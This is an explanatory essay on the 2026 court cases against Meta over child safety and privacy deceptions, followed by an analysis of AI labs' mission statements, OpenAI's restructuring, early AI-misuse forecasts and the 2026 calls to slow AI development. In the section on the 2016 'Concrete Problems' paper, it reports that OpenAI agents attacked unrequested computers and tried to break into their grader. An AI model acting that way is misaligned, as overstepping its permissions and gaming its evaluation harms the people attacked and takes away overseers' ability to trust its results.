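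This kind of misuse was foreseeable after Evgeny Morozov wrote about it in 2011, and by 2018 Zhang had found it and told people who could act. Any company has to rank its problems, and nobody has measured how much effect the fake pages had in either country. But Facebook, which made a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019, could have afforded more staff for these countries and chose to hire few, as it had in Myanmar.

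## 2026: Juries and judges compare public statements with internal records

Until 2026, most of the argument over what Meta knew took place in newspapers and legislatures. That year, American juries heard the company's answer to the documents and had to decide specific questions. The table lists the four most important cases.

| Case | Claim | Main evidence | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
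| New Mexico, child safety | Deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, public nuisance | Internal documents, executives' statements, teachers, medical experts | $375 million in March, $567 million in August | Meta says it will appeal |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Negligence by Meta and YouTube | Internal documents, executives' testimony, her own history | $6 million in March | Both companies said they would appeal |
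| Oakland, the states' joint case | Addictive design, deception, collecting children's data | Internal documents, a former engineering director | $17 billion settlement in August, no verdict | Needed court approval when announced |
| New Mexico, privacy | Deceptive statements | Public statements, internal emails, recorded depositions | $25 billion in October | Meta has signalled an appeal |

### Deception, puffery, negligence and nuisance

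Suppose the imaginary tool-lending site, whose listings showed burglars when lenders would be away, told lenders that only verified neighbours could see those dates, while its managers knew that anyone could. That statement would be deceptive. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers false or misleading statements that a business makes knowingly and that tend to mislead people, even if no one is actually misled. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 per violation. The Act also forbids unconscionable practices, which take grossly unfair advantage of what a customer doesn't know.

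The site's motto, "Every street a community", would be legally safe. Lawyers call such vague praise puffery, and courts don't treat it as a promise, because nobody could prove it false and no sensible customer would rely on it. In 2000 an American appeals court decided that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. Courts would probably treat most mission statements the same way. A company therefore takes a bigger legal risk when it makes a claim people can check, such as Google's 2004 promise not to sell places in its search results, than when it promises to improve the world.

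Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable company would to prevent a foreseeable harm. Of all legal claims, it comes closest to testing whether a company discounted a risk. A lender could sue the site for leaving the dates up after its own count had shown the danger, but she would have to prove that the dates led to the break-in.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air. If the burglaries overwhelmed the town's police, the state could ask a judge to order the site to remedy the harm. New Mexico's courts have applied the idea to a dance hall because of its patrons' litter and noise, so a business can be responsible for a nuisance its customers create.

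### Getting round Section 230

Section 230 had ended the Rohingya refugees' case in April, but it protects websites only from liability for information that others provide. Lawyers for the states and families therefore based their cases on what Meta itself had supplied.

Meta's public statements were the simplest target because they came from the company rather than its users. A court can punish Zuckerberg for a false promise about privacy without treating Facebook as the publisher of anyone's posts.

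Plaintiffs also targeted design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, which later ruled against the Rohingya, let the case proceed because the parents' complaint was about a dangerous product, not a message. Nevada's supreme court reasoned similarly in 2025 about features that kept young people on TikTok.

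When a feature chooses which posts users see, its design is hard to separate from publishing. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard New Mexico's child safety case, relied on both decisions in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for the effects of its features. But he refused to order changes to autoplay, endless scrolling or the algorithms that recommend posts, partly because such an order might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also thought it unfair to restrict Meta while its competitors kept the same features. Meta can now argue on appeal that features the judge would not restrict should not have contributed to its liability.

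### New Mexico's child safety case

The jury sat from 2 February to 24 March. According to PBS, it considered whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and others had misled users. MLex reports that jurors found 37,500 deceptive violations and 37,500 unconscionable ones, and set the maximum penalty for each. At $5,000 per violation, the total was $375 million. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) had put the possible penalty at over $2 billion.

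The judge told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury estimated that the deception affected 37,500 young people, which would be roughly one in five of the about 195,000 teenagers in the state who used Instagram each month in early 2024. The estimate doesn't measure how many became ill.

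In May, Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury. Meta's lawyers argued by analogy that a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions but shouldn't demolish the factory. He accepted the analogy and treated psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. The evidence included a 2018 internal report that described endless scrolling and similar features as "addictive-like".

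Biedscheid also found that Meta's enforcement reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. The very low public figure for bullying on Instagram came from these reports, so the finding means that publishing accurate numbers may not be adequate disclosure.

His order of 6 August requires Meta to pay $567 million over and above the jury's penalty, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed 15 years of spending. He allowed five, and reduced the sum because other companies had contributed to the harm. He also ordered Meta to do the following in New Mexico:

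- Stop most notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours.
- Hide "like" counts from them unless a parent agrees to show them.
- Limit them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together, which is about three hours a day.
- Never recommend a child's account to an adult who has no connection to the child.
- Disable all of an adult's accounts after one instance of child sexual exploitation, a far stricter rule than the 17 strikes that Vaishnavi Jayakumar described.

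The judge also found that Meta's platforms help people stay in touch with their families, help members of marginalised groups find each other and bring customers to small businesses. He said he didn't want to make the platforms unworkable.

Meta spent much of the trial showing how often teenagers get round its age checks, but then, in the judge's words, "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its AI chatbots. He wrote that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", and told Meta to prevent romantic or sexual conversations between its chatbots and under-18s.

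### How the judge decided what caused the harm

Zachary Ward, an expert in decision science, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students for the state, adjusted for the other factors it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. He estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had one without social media. That was one in ten of all children in the age group. The two figures imply that nearly half of all children that age had a concern, so the category must be broad.

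A survey that asks about mood and social media use at the same time can't show which came first, and it can't adjust for factors it didn't record. Ward's estimate is also large compared with the better evidence. If mental health follows a bell curve, his estimate implies a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations, three times the effect that Luca Braghieri and colleagues found when Facebook reached American colleges. Today's apps may affect children more strongly than the Facebook of 2005 affected students, but this kind of survey can't confirm that.

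Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought their analysis was too restrictive. He preferred witnesses who had considered the evidence as a whole, including Jean Twenge, who had long argued that social media was harming girls. He also remarked that none of Meta's experts regularly treated patients, but this is a weak objection because Ward and the state's epidemiologist also work mainly with data.

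The legal test explains much of the disagreement. Under New Mexico law, a cause must be "a significant link" to the harm and may act together with other causes. In a civil case, the state only has to show that this is more likely than not. A judge can properly find causation while researchers still disagree about the size of the effect, or even its direction for particular children. Ward's figures also covered social media in general. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied partly on teachers, who told him that Instagram caused the most trouble in their schools.

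Meta vowed to appeal and said that it had been "transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors and harmful content", according to *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). Its response is about misuse, but much of the ruling is about harm caused by design, such as notifications that keep a 14-year-old awake. The jury's penalty and the judge's order total $942 million, or about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit.

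### One young woman in Los Angeles

On 25 March, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by a single user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old identified in court papers as K.G.M., had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. She said the design of the apps had addicted her and worsened her depression. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

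The jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger. They awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% of it, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta had argued that the plaintiff's troubles came from a difficult home life, and said that nobody can attribute a teenager's mental health to one app. Google, which owns YouTube, said the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and not a social media site. Google's distinction has some merit, since people can watch YouTube without friends or followers, but autoplay and recommendations don't depend on either.

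The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and in a Californian civil trial the agreement of nine of the 12 jurors is enough. The verdict is evidence about her case but little evidence about the average teenager, because a small effect across the population is compatible with serious harm to one girl who was on the apps for most of the day. Fortune (2026) noted on the day of the verdict that thousands of families have sued. The result gave both sides a first indication of what such a claim might be worth, although another plaintiff with a different history could lose.

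### The states' settlement

The Oakland trial, where jurors saw Meta's study of what it called "the young ones", ended early when Meta settled the claims of 47 states. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay them $17 billion over ten years, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Zuckerberg had not yet testified. Meta gave the total as $18 billion, apparently because its figure included a large award to Texas.

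Meta also agreed to set a hard daily time limit for children, stop notifications during school hours, strengthen age checks and parental controls, and limit "like" counts. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work. This is an improvement because Meta had mostly judged its own safety features until then, and outside testers had found many of them ineffective.

The states receive about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit and a block at night, and together pay the same amount. The remaining $12.4 billion or so comes to $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The condition may partly reflect Meta's self-interest, since it lets Meta press its rivals to accept the same costs. It also addresses a problem Biedscheid had identified, that teenagers who reach a limit on one app can move to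 another.

The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. Even a 1.2% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about $17 billion, so a company confident of its innocence might also have settled. The documents and testimony already presented to jurors remain evidence, but nobody had ruled on them.

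### The privacy case, statement by statement

The August settlement included a release from future claims over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Hendricks (2026) says in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Meta paid $459 million to resolve the matter with 46 states and two territories. New Mexico had sued in 2021 and went to trial alone on 8 September.

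Unusually, the jury in Santa Fe judged Facebook's public statements one at a time. Hendrix counts 29 statements, 26 of which jurors found wilfully deceptive. (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) says that they assessed 34.) The state played recorded depositions in which its lawyer questioned Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer, about what the company had said and done.

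One of the rejected statements is Zuckerberg's 2010 promise to users, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone," which appears in *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026). Facebook could argue that this was literally true because it sold advertisers access to users, not files about them. But it also gave developers users' data in exchange for apps that brought in more people, and its executives later discussed charging for access. Most users would probably have seen little difference between that exchange and a sale.

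The promises Facebook made after the scandal are easier to judge because they described what it would do. It said it would tell users when apps had misused their data, but according to Judge Francis Mathew's later order, it notified users about two apps out of thousands. TechSpot's *A jury found Facebook guilty of 43 million privacy violations* adds that the company had promised to investigate outside apps and carry out forensic audits, and that jurors found these statements deceptive too.

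Jurors also rejected some, but not all, of Facebook's claims about hate speech, violence and misinformation. Schuettler (2026) reports in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that they decided the state had not proved that Facebook lied about removing harmful content, including COVID-19 misinformation. This suggests that the jurors weren't simply punishing an unpopular company, though it doesn't make Facebook's claims about removing that content true.

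Facebook's lawyers told the jury that it removes 99% of the content that breaks its rules. Such percentages need to be read carefully, because for years the figure Facebook publicised for hate speech was the share of removed posts that its software had found before anyone complained. That figure left out the hate speech Facebook never removed. One of the documents Frances Haugen copied contains an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. The company has replied that users rarely see such posts, and that this is the measure that matters.

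All of these statements were specific enough to compare with a record. The state's case was about privacy, investigations of apps and the removal of posts, and the jury didn't have to decide whether Facebook had made the world more open and connected. That promise is probably puffery. The case gives other companies a reason to keep their mission statements vague and to check with their engineers before promising an audit.

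A finding of wilful deception depends on what the company knew when it spoke, so it is strong evidence of knowledge and leaves less room for hindsight than a finding about what Facebook should have predicted. Mathew wrote that Facebook continued to make promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. He quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should have a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". The 26 statements covered more than 11 years, and many came from Zuckerberg or Sandberg.

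### From 26 statements to $25 billion

The jury counted one violation for every person in the presumed audience of each statement:

| Where the statements appeared | Statements | Violations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 |
| Facebook's own channels, such as its newsroom and earnings calls | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 |
| All | 26 | | 43,899,720 |

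The larger audience is roughly the entire population of New Mexico, and the smaller is an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020, so a resident who used Facebook counts 26 times.

At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion, more than Meta's entire revenue in 2025. Mathew said the violations justified the maximum but cut the total on 21 October:

| | Total | Per violation |
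|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | $219.5 billion | $5,000 |
| New Mexico's request | $35 billion to $40 billion | About $800 to $910 |
| Mathew's order | $25 billion | About $570 |
| The most Meta said it should pay | $3.45 billion | About $79 |

Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson objected that the jury had not found that the statements reached anyone in New Mexico or did any harm there, ABC News reports. This is a weak defence against the charge of deception, because New Mexico's law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement, but it is a much better objection to the size of the penalty. Jurors in the child safety case counted only young people whom the missing information had affected, and reached 75,000, while those in the privacy case counted everyone who might have heard the statements. Mathew had some evidence of harm, since apps linked to misuse had reached the data of at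 least 1.1 million New Mexicans, but this doesn't show that there were 43.9 million separate deceptions.

Meta has also argued that the law doesn't protect people who weren't using Facebook. If the jury had used the smaller audience for all 26 statements, the count would have fallen by 18%, and at $570 each the penalty would still exceed $20 billion. Meta's constitutional arguments could save it more. Nicholson told the court that a huge penalty would violate the state and federal constitutions' bans on excessive fines. A Meta spokesman has claimed a First Amendment right to manage its platforms as it sees fit, but that argument is stronger for decisions about what to remove than for false statements about those decisions.

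Before the order, Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, doubted that the case would "effectively" penalise such a profitable company. Meta's shares were up 2% after Mathew announced the sum, a few hours before the company's quarterly results. Still, $25 billion is about 40% of Meta's profit for 2025 and more than 50 times what the other states accepted for their Cambridge Analytica claims. The other states' money is more certain, because an appeals court could still reduce or overturn New Mexico's award.

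Mathew has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor New Mexico wants. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years, while interest accrues at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. If Meta appeals for four years and loses, it will owe about $40 billion, the most New Mexico asked for.

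## 2015 to 2026: What AI labs promise and which dangers they name

In February 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces an email in which he reasoned that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December, he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

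The platforms' early mission statements promised benefits without mentioning dangers. AI labs promise larger benefits, and several also warn that their products could cause disasters. Critics say these warnings are good advertising and invite rules that suit the largest companies, though the warnings could have both effects and still be sincere.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

OpenAI's nonprofit states its mission on the tax return it files every year. The statement has some legal weight, because the American tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) collected these statements in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

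| Tax years | Aim | Safety | Money and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole" | Help the world build safe AI | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; share plans openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | Same | Same | Financial clause stays, openness goes |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | Financial clause stays |
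| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Financial clause stays |
| 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same | Financial clause stays |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI's tax return for 2024 was the first in which its mission didn't mention safety in any form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but her own list has it only for 2022 and 2023, though the adjective "safe" goes back to 2016. The list also contains six versions of the statement, which makes five changes rather than the six in the title.

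Altman signed that return, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on 17 November 2025. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" still appears further down, in an account of the year's work. By then the nonprofit mainly owned other companies. In 2024 it had one employee and spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants.

### Two readings of the change

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change in OpenAI's mission while reviewing the form. He argues that OpenAI was signalling that profits now mattered more than safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He points out that the new wording arrived as OpenAI became a more conventional business, and that it will be harder to hold directors to a duty their mission doesn't mention.

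Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it rephrased the mission and still planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The new wording also long predated the tax return. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told Congress in April 2018 that OpenAI's goal was to ensure that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity". The full sentence is in the Charter that OpenAI published the same month, where it introduces a list of safety commitments.

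OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" in 2025 may have been only an editorial change, since the sentence that replaced the old wording dates from 2018. That history doesn't explain why OpenAI also removed the clause about financial return, which had been in every filing from 2016 to 2023 and which an outsider could test. The clause had been hard to believe since 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and promised Microsoft a share of profits of up to 100 times its initial investment. Removing it made the mission statement more accurate, but only because OpenAI was no longer the kind of organisation the clause described.

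The Charter was unusually specific. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". It accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, meaning a duty to put humanity's interests first, and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also worried that a race to build AGI could leave no time for safety. If a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

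No platform had made a promise like that. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and humanity can't sue a company that neglects its duty. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, they leave out the promise to step aside, and in them OpenAI acknowledges that it is now "a much larger force in the world".

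### The restructuring of 2025

In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a company with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed on a restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took 26% of a new company called OpenAI Group. Microsoft took 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

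OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh. Ebrahim lists three further conditions. A safety committee of the foundation's board can potentially halt a release. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not money, on safety and security issues. The foundation appoints all these directors.

The nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its share of the profits, but Ebrahim's own list shows that it has not given up that much of its vote on who runs the company. He therefore overstates the loss when he writes that it has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. His better objection is that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. He also compares the deal with that of Health Net, a Californian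 health insurer. When Health Net converted to a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions to protect charitable assets and predicted that "safety will be prioritized". The committee's power to stop a release is more useful evidence than the wording of any mission statement, though that power is hard to assess because nobody has used it in public.

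### What six labs promise

The table compares the labs on four points, using their mission statements and the main essays and public statements of their leaders.

| Lab and aim | Measurable benefit | Named harm | Named bad actor | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AGI that benefits all of humanity | A "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth | Loss of control, concentrated power | Few, and mostly in general terms | Public benefit corporation |
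| Anthropic: AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Terrorists, authoritarian states, AI companies | Public benefit corporation |
| Google DeepMind: build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Scientific results, such as protein structures | Loss of human control | People who turn AI to harmful ends | None of its own |
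| Meta: "personal superintelligence" for everyone | None | "Novel safety concerns" | None | None |
| Microsoft: empower every person and organisation | None | AI that people can't control | None | None |
| xAI: understand the universe | None | Human extinction, in Musk's own statements | None | Benefit corporation status, dropped by May 2024 |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most testable promises. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. People will be able to check this by counting the cures by 2036, while Facebook's promise of an "open and connected" world could never be checked that way. The prediction is still imprecise, because he wrote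 "could" and didn't define a major disease.

Altman's promises are broader and less exact. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024) he looked forward to fixing the climate and discovering all of physics, and thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America, noting that average lifespan rose by about 23 years by the end of the century, partly through advances that electricity made possible. The analogy is fair for a technology with many uses, but it assumes that AI will turn out like electricity. They give one date, March 2028, by which they expect AI may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. That is a forecast about OpenAI's productivity, and the public benefit depends on what the research produces.

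Google DeepMind has the best evidence of a benefit already delivered. Its AlphaFold system predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and the company released the predictions for free. Biologists can check them in a laboratory. Two of the company's scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

Meta's statement most resembles the old platform style. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would help people pursue their own goals and become better friends to each other. He mentioned new safety concerns and the possibility that AI might replace "large swaths of society", but he didn't describe anyone who might misuse the product, which is surprising after Myanmar, Cambridge Analytica and the scam advertisements.

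Amodei goes furthest in naming bad actors. His January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" covers terrorists, the Chinese Communist Party and AI companies, one of which he runs. He thought these companies might use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users. The closest equivalent in the platforms' early statements was a complaint about spammers.

### How binding the duties are

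The labs' legal promises are more binding than a slogan but weaker than they sound. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the stated benefit, but the law lets them decide how. In Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. People harmed by the product have no claim under this rule.

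Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began. Willison (2026) reports that the company promised in its 2021 incorporation papers to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use a vaguer phrase, "the long term benefit of humanity". The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the mission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share offering documents, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) likewise found "wiggle room" in the filing.

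Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October, six weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger in it, mentioning existential risk only briefly. Anthropic's public essays are more alarming, so a reader who wants to know what the company foresees has to read both the essays and the filing. Facebook did the reverse in 2012, when Zuckerberg's letter left out bad actors and the risk factors written by lawyers mentioned some of them.

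Voluntary promises are easier to withdraw. In its 2018 AI principles, Google ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those exclusions in February 2025, citing global competition for AI leadership. xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a similar legal form, and gave up that status within about 14 months.

### The forecasts of 2018 and 2019

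A lab that names dangers may still name the wrong ones, and one early set of predictions is now old enough to check. In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, civil society and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The group included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic. The paper covered systems that already existed or were plausible within five years, so its forecast ran to early 2023.

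The researchers expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, new ones possible, and attacks overall better targeted and harder to trace. They illustrated this with short stories. In one, the administrator of a security system infects her computer by opening a brochure about model trains, a hobby that attackers had found on her Facebook profile. In another, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. The researchers did not cover accidents or indirect effects such as mass unemployment, so they should not be faulted for failing to predict those.

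A year later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on eight million web pages that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages:

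| Date in 2019 | Size (millions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training) | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | OpenAI withheld the full model, and some researchers accused it of hype |
| May | 355 | OpenAI began sharing larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 | Two graduate students released their own copy of the full-sized model |
| November | 1,500 | OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

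The fear had some basis. In tests at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. But the feared surge in fakes didn't come in those nine months. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was too weak, since it tended to lose coherence after a few paragraphs. The graduate students' copy suggests that withholding GPT-2 did little to stop a determined bad actor.

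### What OpenAI found in 2022

GPT-3, the next model, ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could see what customers did with it. In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. It had built its defences around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malicious software. It then found misuse it hadn't anticipated, or hadn't expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

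The report covers only people who used OpenAI's service. It is good evidence of what ordinary misuse looked like, but the small share of political misuse does little to show that propagandists weren't interested in AI, since a propaganda agency might well have avoided a supplier that monitored its users.

| Danger | Who forecast it | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | OpenAI, 2019 | Common enough by 2022 for OpenAI to single it out | Hit, though the medical products were a surprise |
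| Impersonation with fake voices and video | The 2018 researchers | In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues | Hit, a year late |
| Automated hacking | The 2018 researchers | In 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that its model had largely carried out | Hit, two years late |
| Political disinformation | Both | Less prominent by 2022 than OpenAI had expected | Right kind of harm, too much weight |
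| Terrorist attacks with service robots | The 2018 researchers | No known case like the one in their story | Miss so far |
| Racist role-play | Neither | OpenAI found it in 2022 | Unlisted |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Neither | Families have since sued over deaths | Unlisted |

The researchers of 2018 predicted the kinds of attack well but were worse at judging which would come first and who would suffer. They discussed fabricated video mostly as a danger to politics, but the security firm Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of the fabricated videos it counted were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. A long list of dangers is bound to contain some that come true, as with the risk factors in a share prospectus. Accurate priorities therefore matter most to a company deciding where to put its staff, and OpenAI had to change its priorities after launch.

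The harms missing from both lists were foreseeable. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot he had written in the 1960s. But the forecasters of 2018 were looking for malicious people, so they overlooked harms that involve no malice, such as those to a lonely user who talks to a chatbot all night. Facebook had also found such design harms harder to see than misuse.

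A 2016 prediction about AI's own behaviour has held up well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and five colleagues, described "reward hacking", in which a system that earns points for a task may find a way to get the points without doing the task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might close its eyes. In the summer of 2026, by Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. OpenAI can't treat that kind of behaviour as a surprise, because the 2016 paper had described the mechanism as well as the danger and so given engineers something to test for.

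### Why a warning can pay

A warning about a product can also advertise it. If OpenAI thinks a program is too dangerous to release, readers will assume it's powerful, and GPT-2 got far more press coverage than a text generator normally would have. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the GPT-2 announcement. The timing is consistent with the warning having helped attract the investment but doesn't prove it, because Microsoft had engineers who could judge the technology for themselves.

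"The Adolescence of Technology" drew the same suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which had an advance copy of the 38-page essay, quoted Amodei's warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Quartz thought the essay also worked as "a positioning statement". A company that says its product resembles a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is both warning governments and promoting the product to customers.

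Amodei's own account of Anthropic's strategy partly supports this. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The strategy works only if a reputation for safety wins staff and customers, so nobody can expect Anthropic's warnings to be free of self-interest. That doesn't make the warnings false, just as a hospital's low infection rate isn't false because the hospital gains from publishing it.

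The best evidence that the labs' warnings are sincere comes from before 2016. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence ten months before OpenAI was founded, so he probably did not invent the fear to sell ChatGPT, though he may since have found it useful.

The other suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. Suppose audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year. A lab with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half of its revenue. Facebook faced the same charge after Zuckerberg asked governments for new internet rules in March 2019, when the company was already enormous and the harms were public knowledge.

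### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the capture theory got a proper test. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the swarm incident had shown what badly trained agents might do when they became more capable. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading lab lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
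2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed within hours. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

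David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, told the labs to slow down if they wanted to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his argument that the labs were themselves the frontier of AI development, so they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to. He wanted them to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to let product liability discipline them, since people can sue over harmful products. Liability has the advantage of not requiring a new agency, but it works after the damage, and the labs were describing damage that no company could pay for. Their legal worry was also real, because antitrust law was written to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less.

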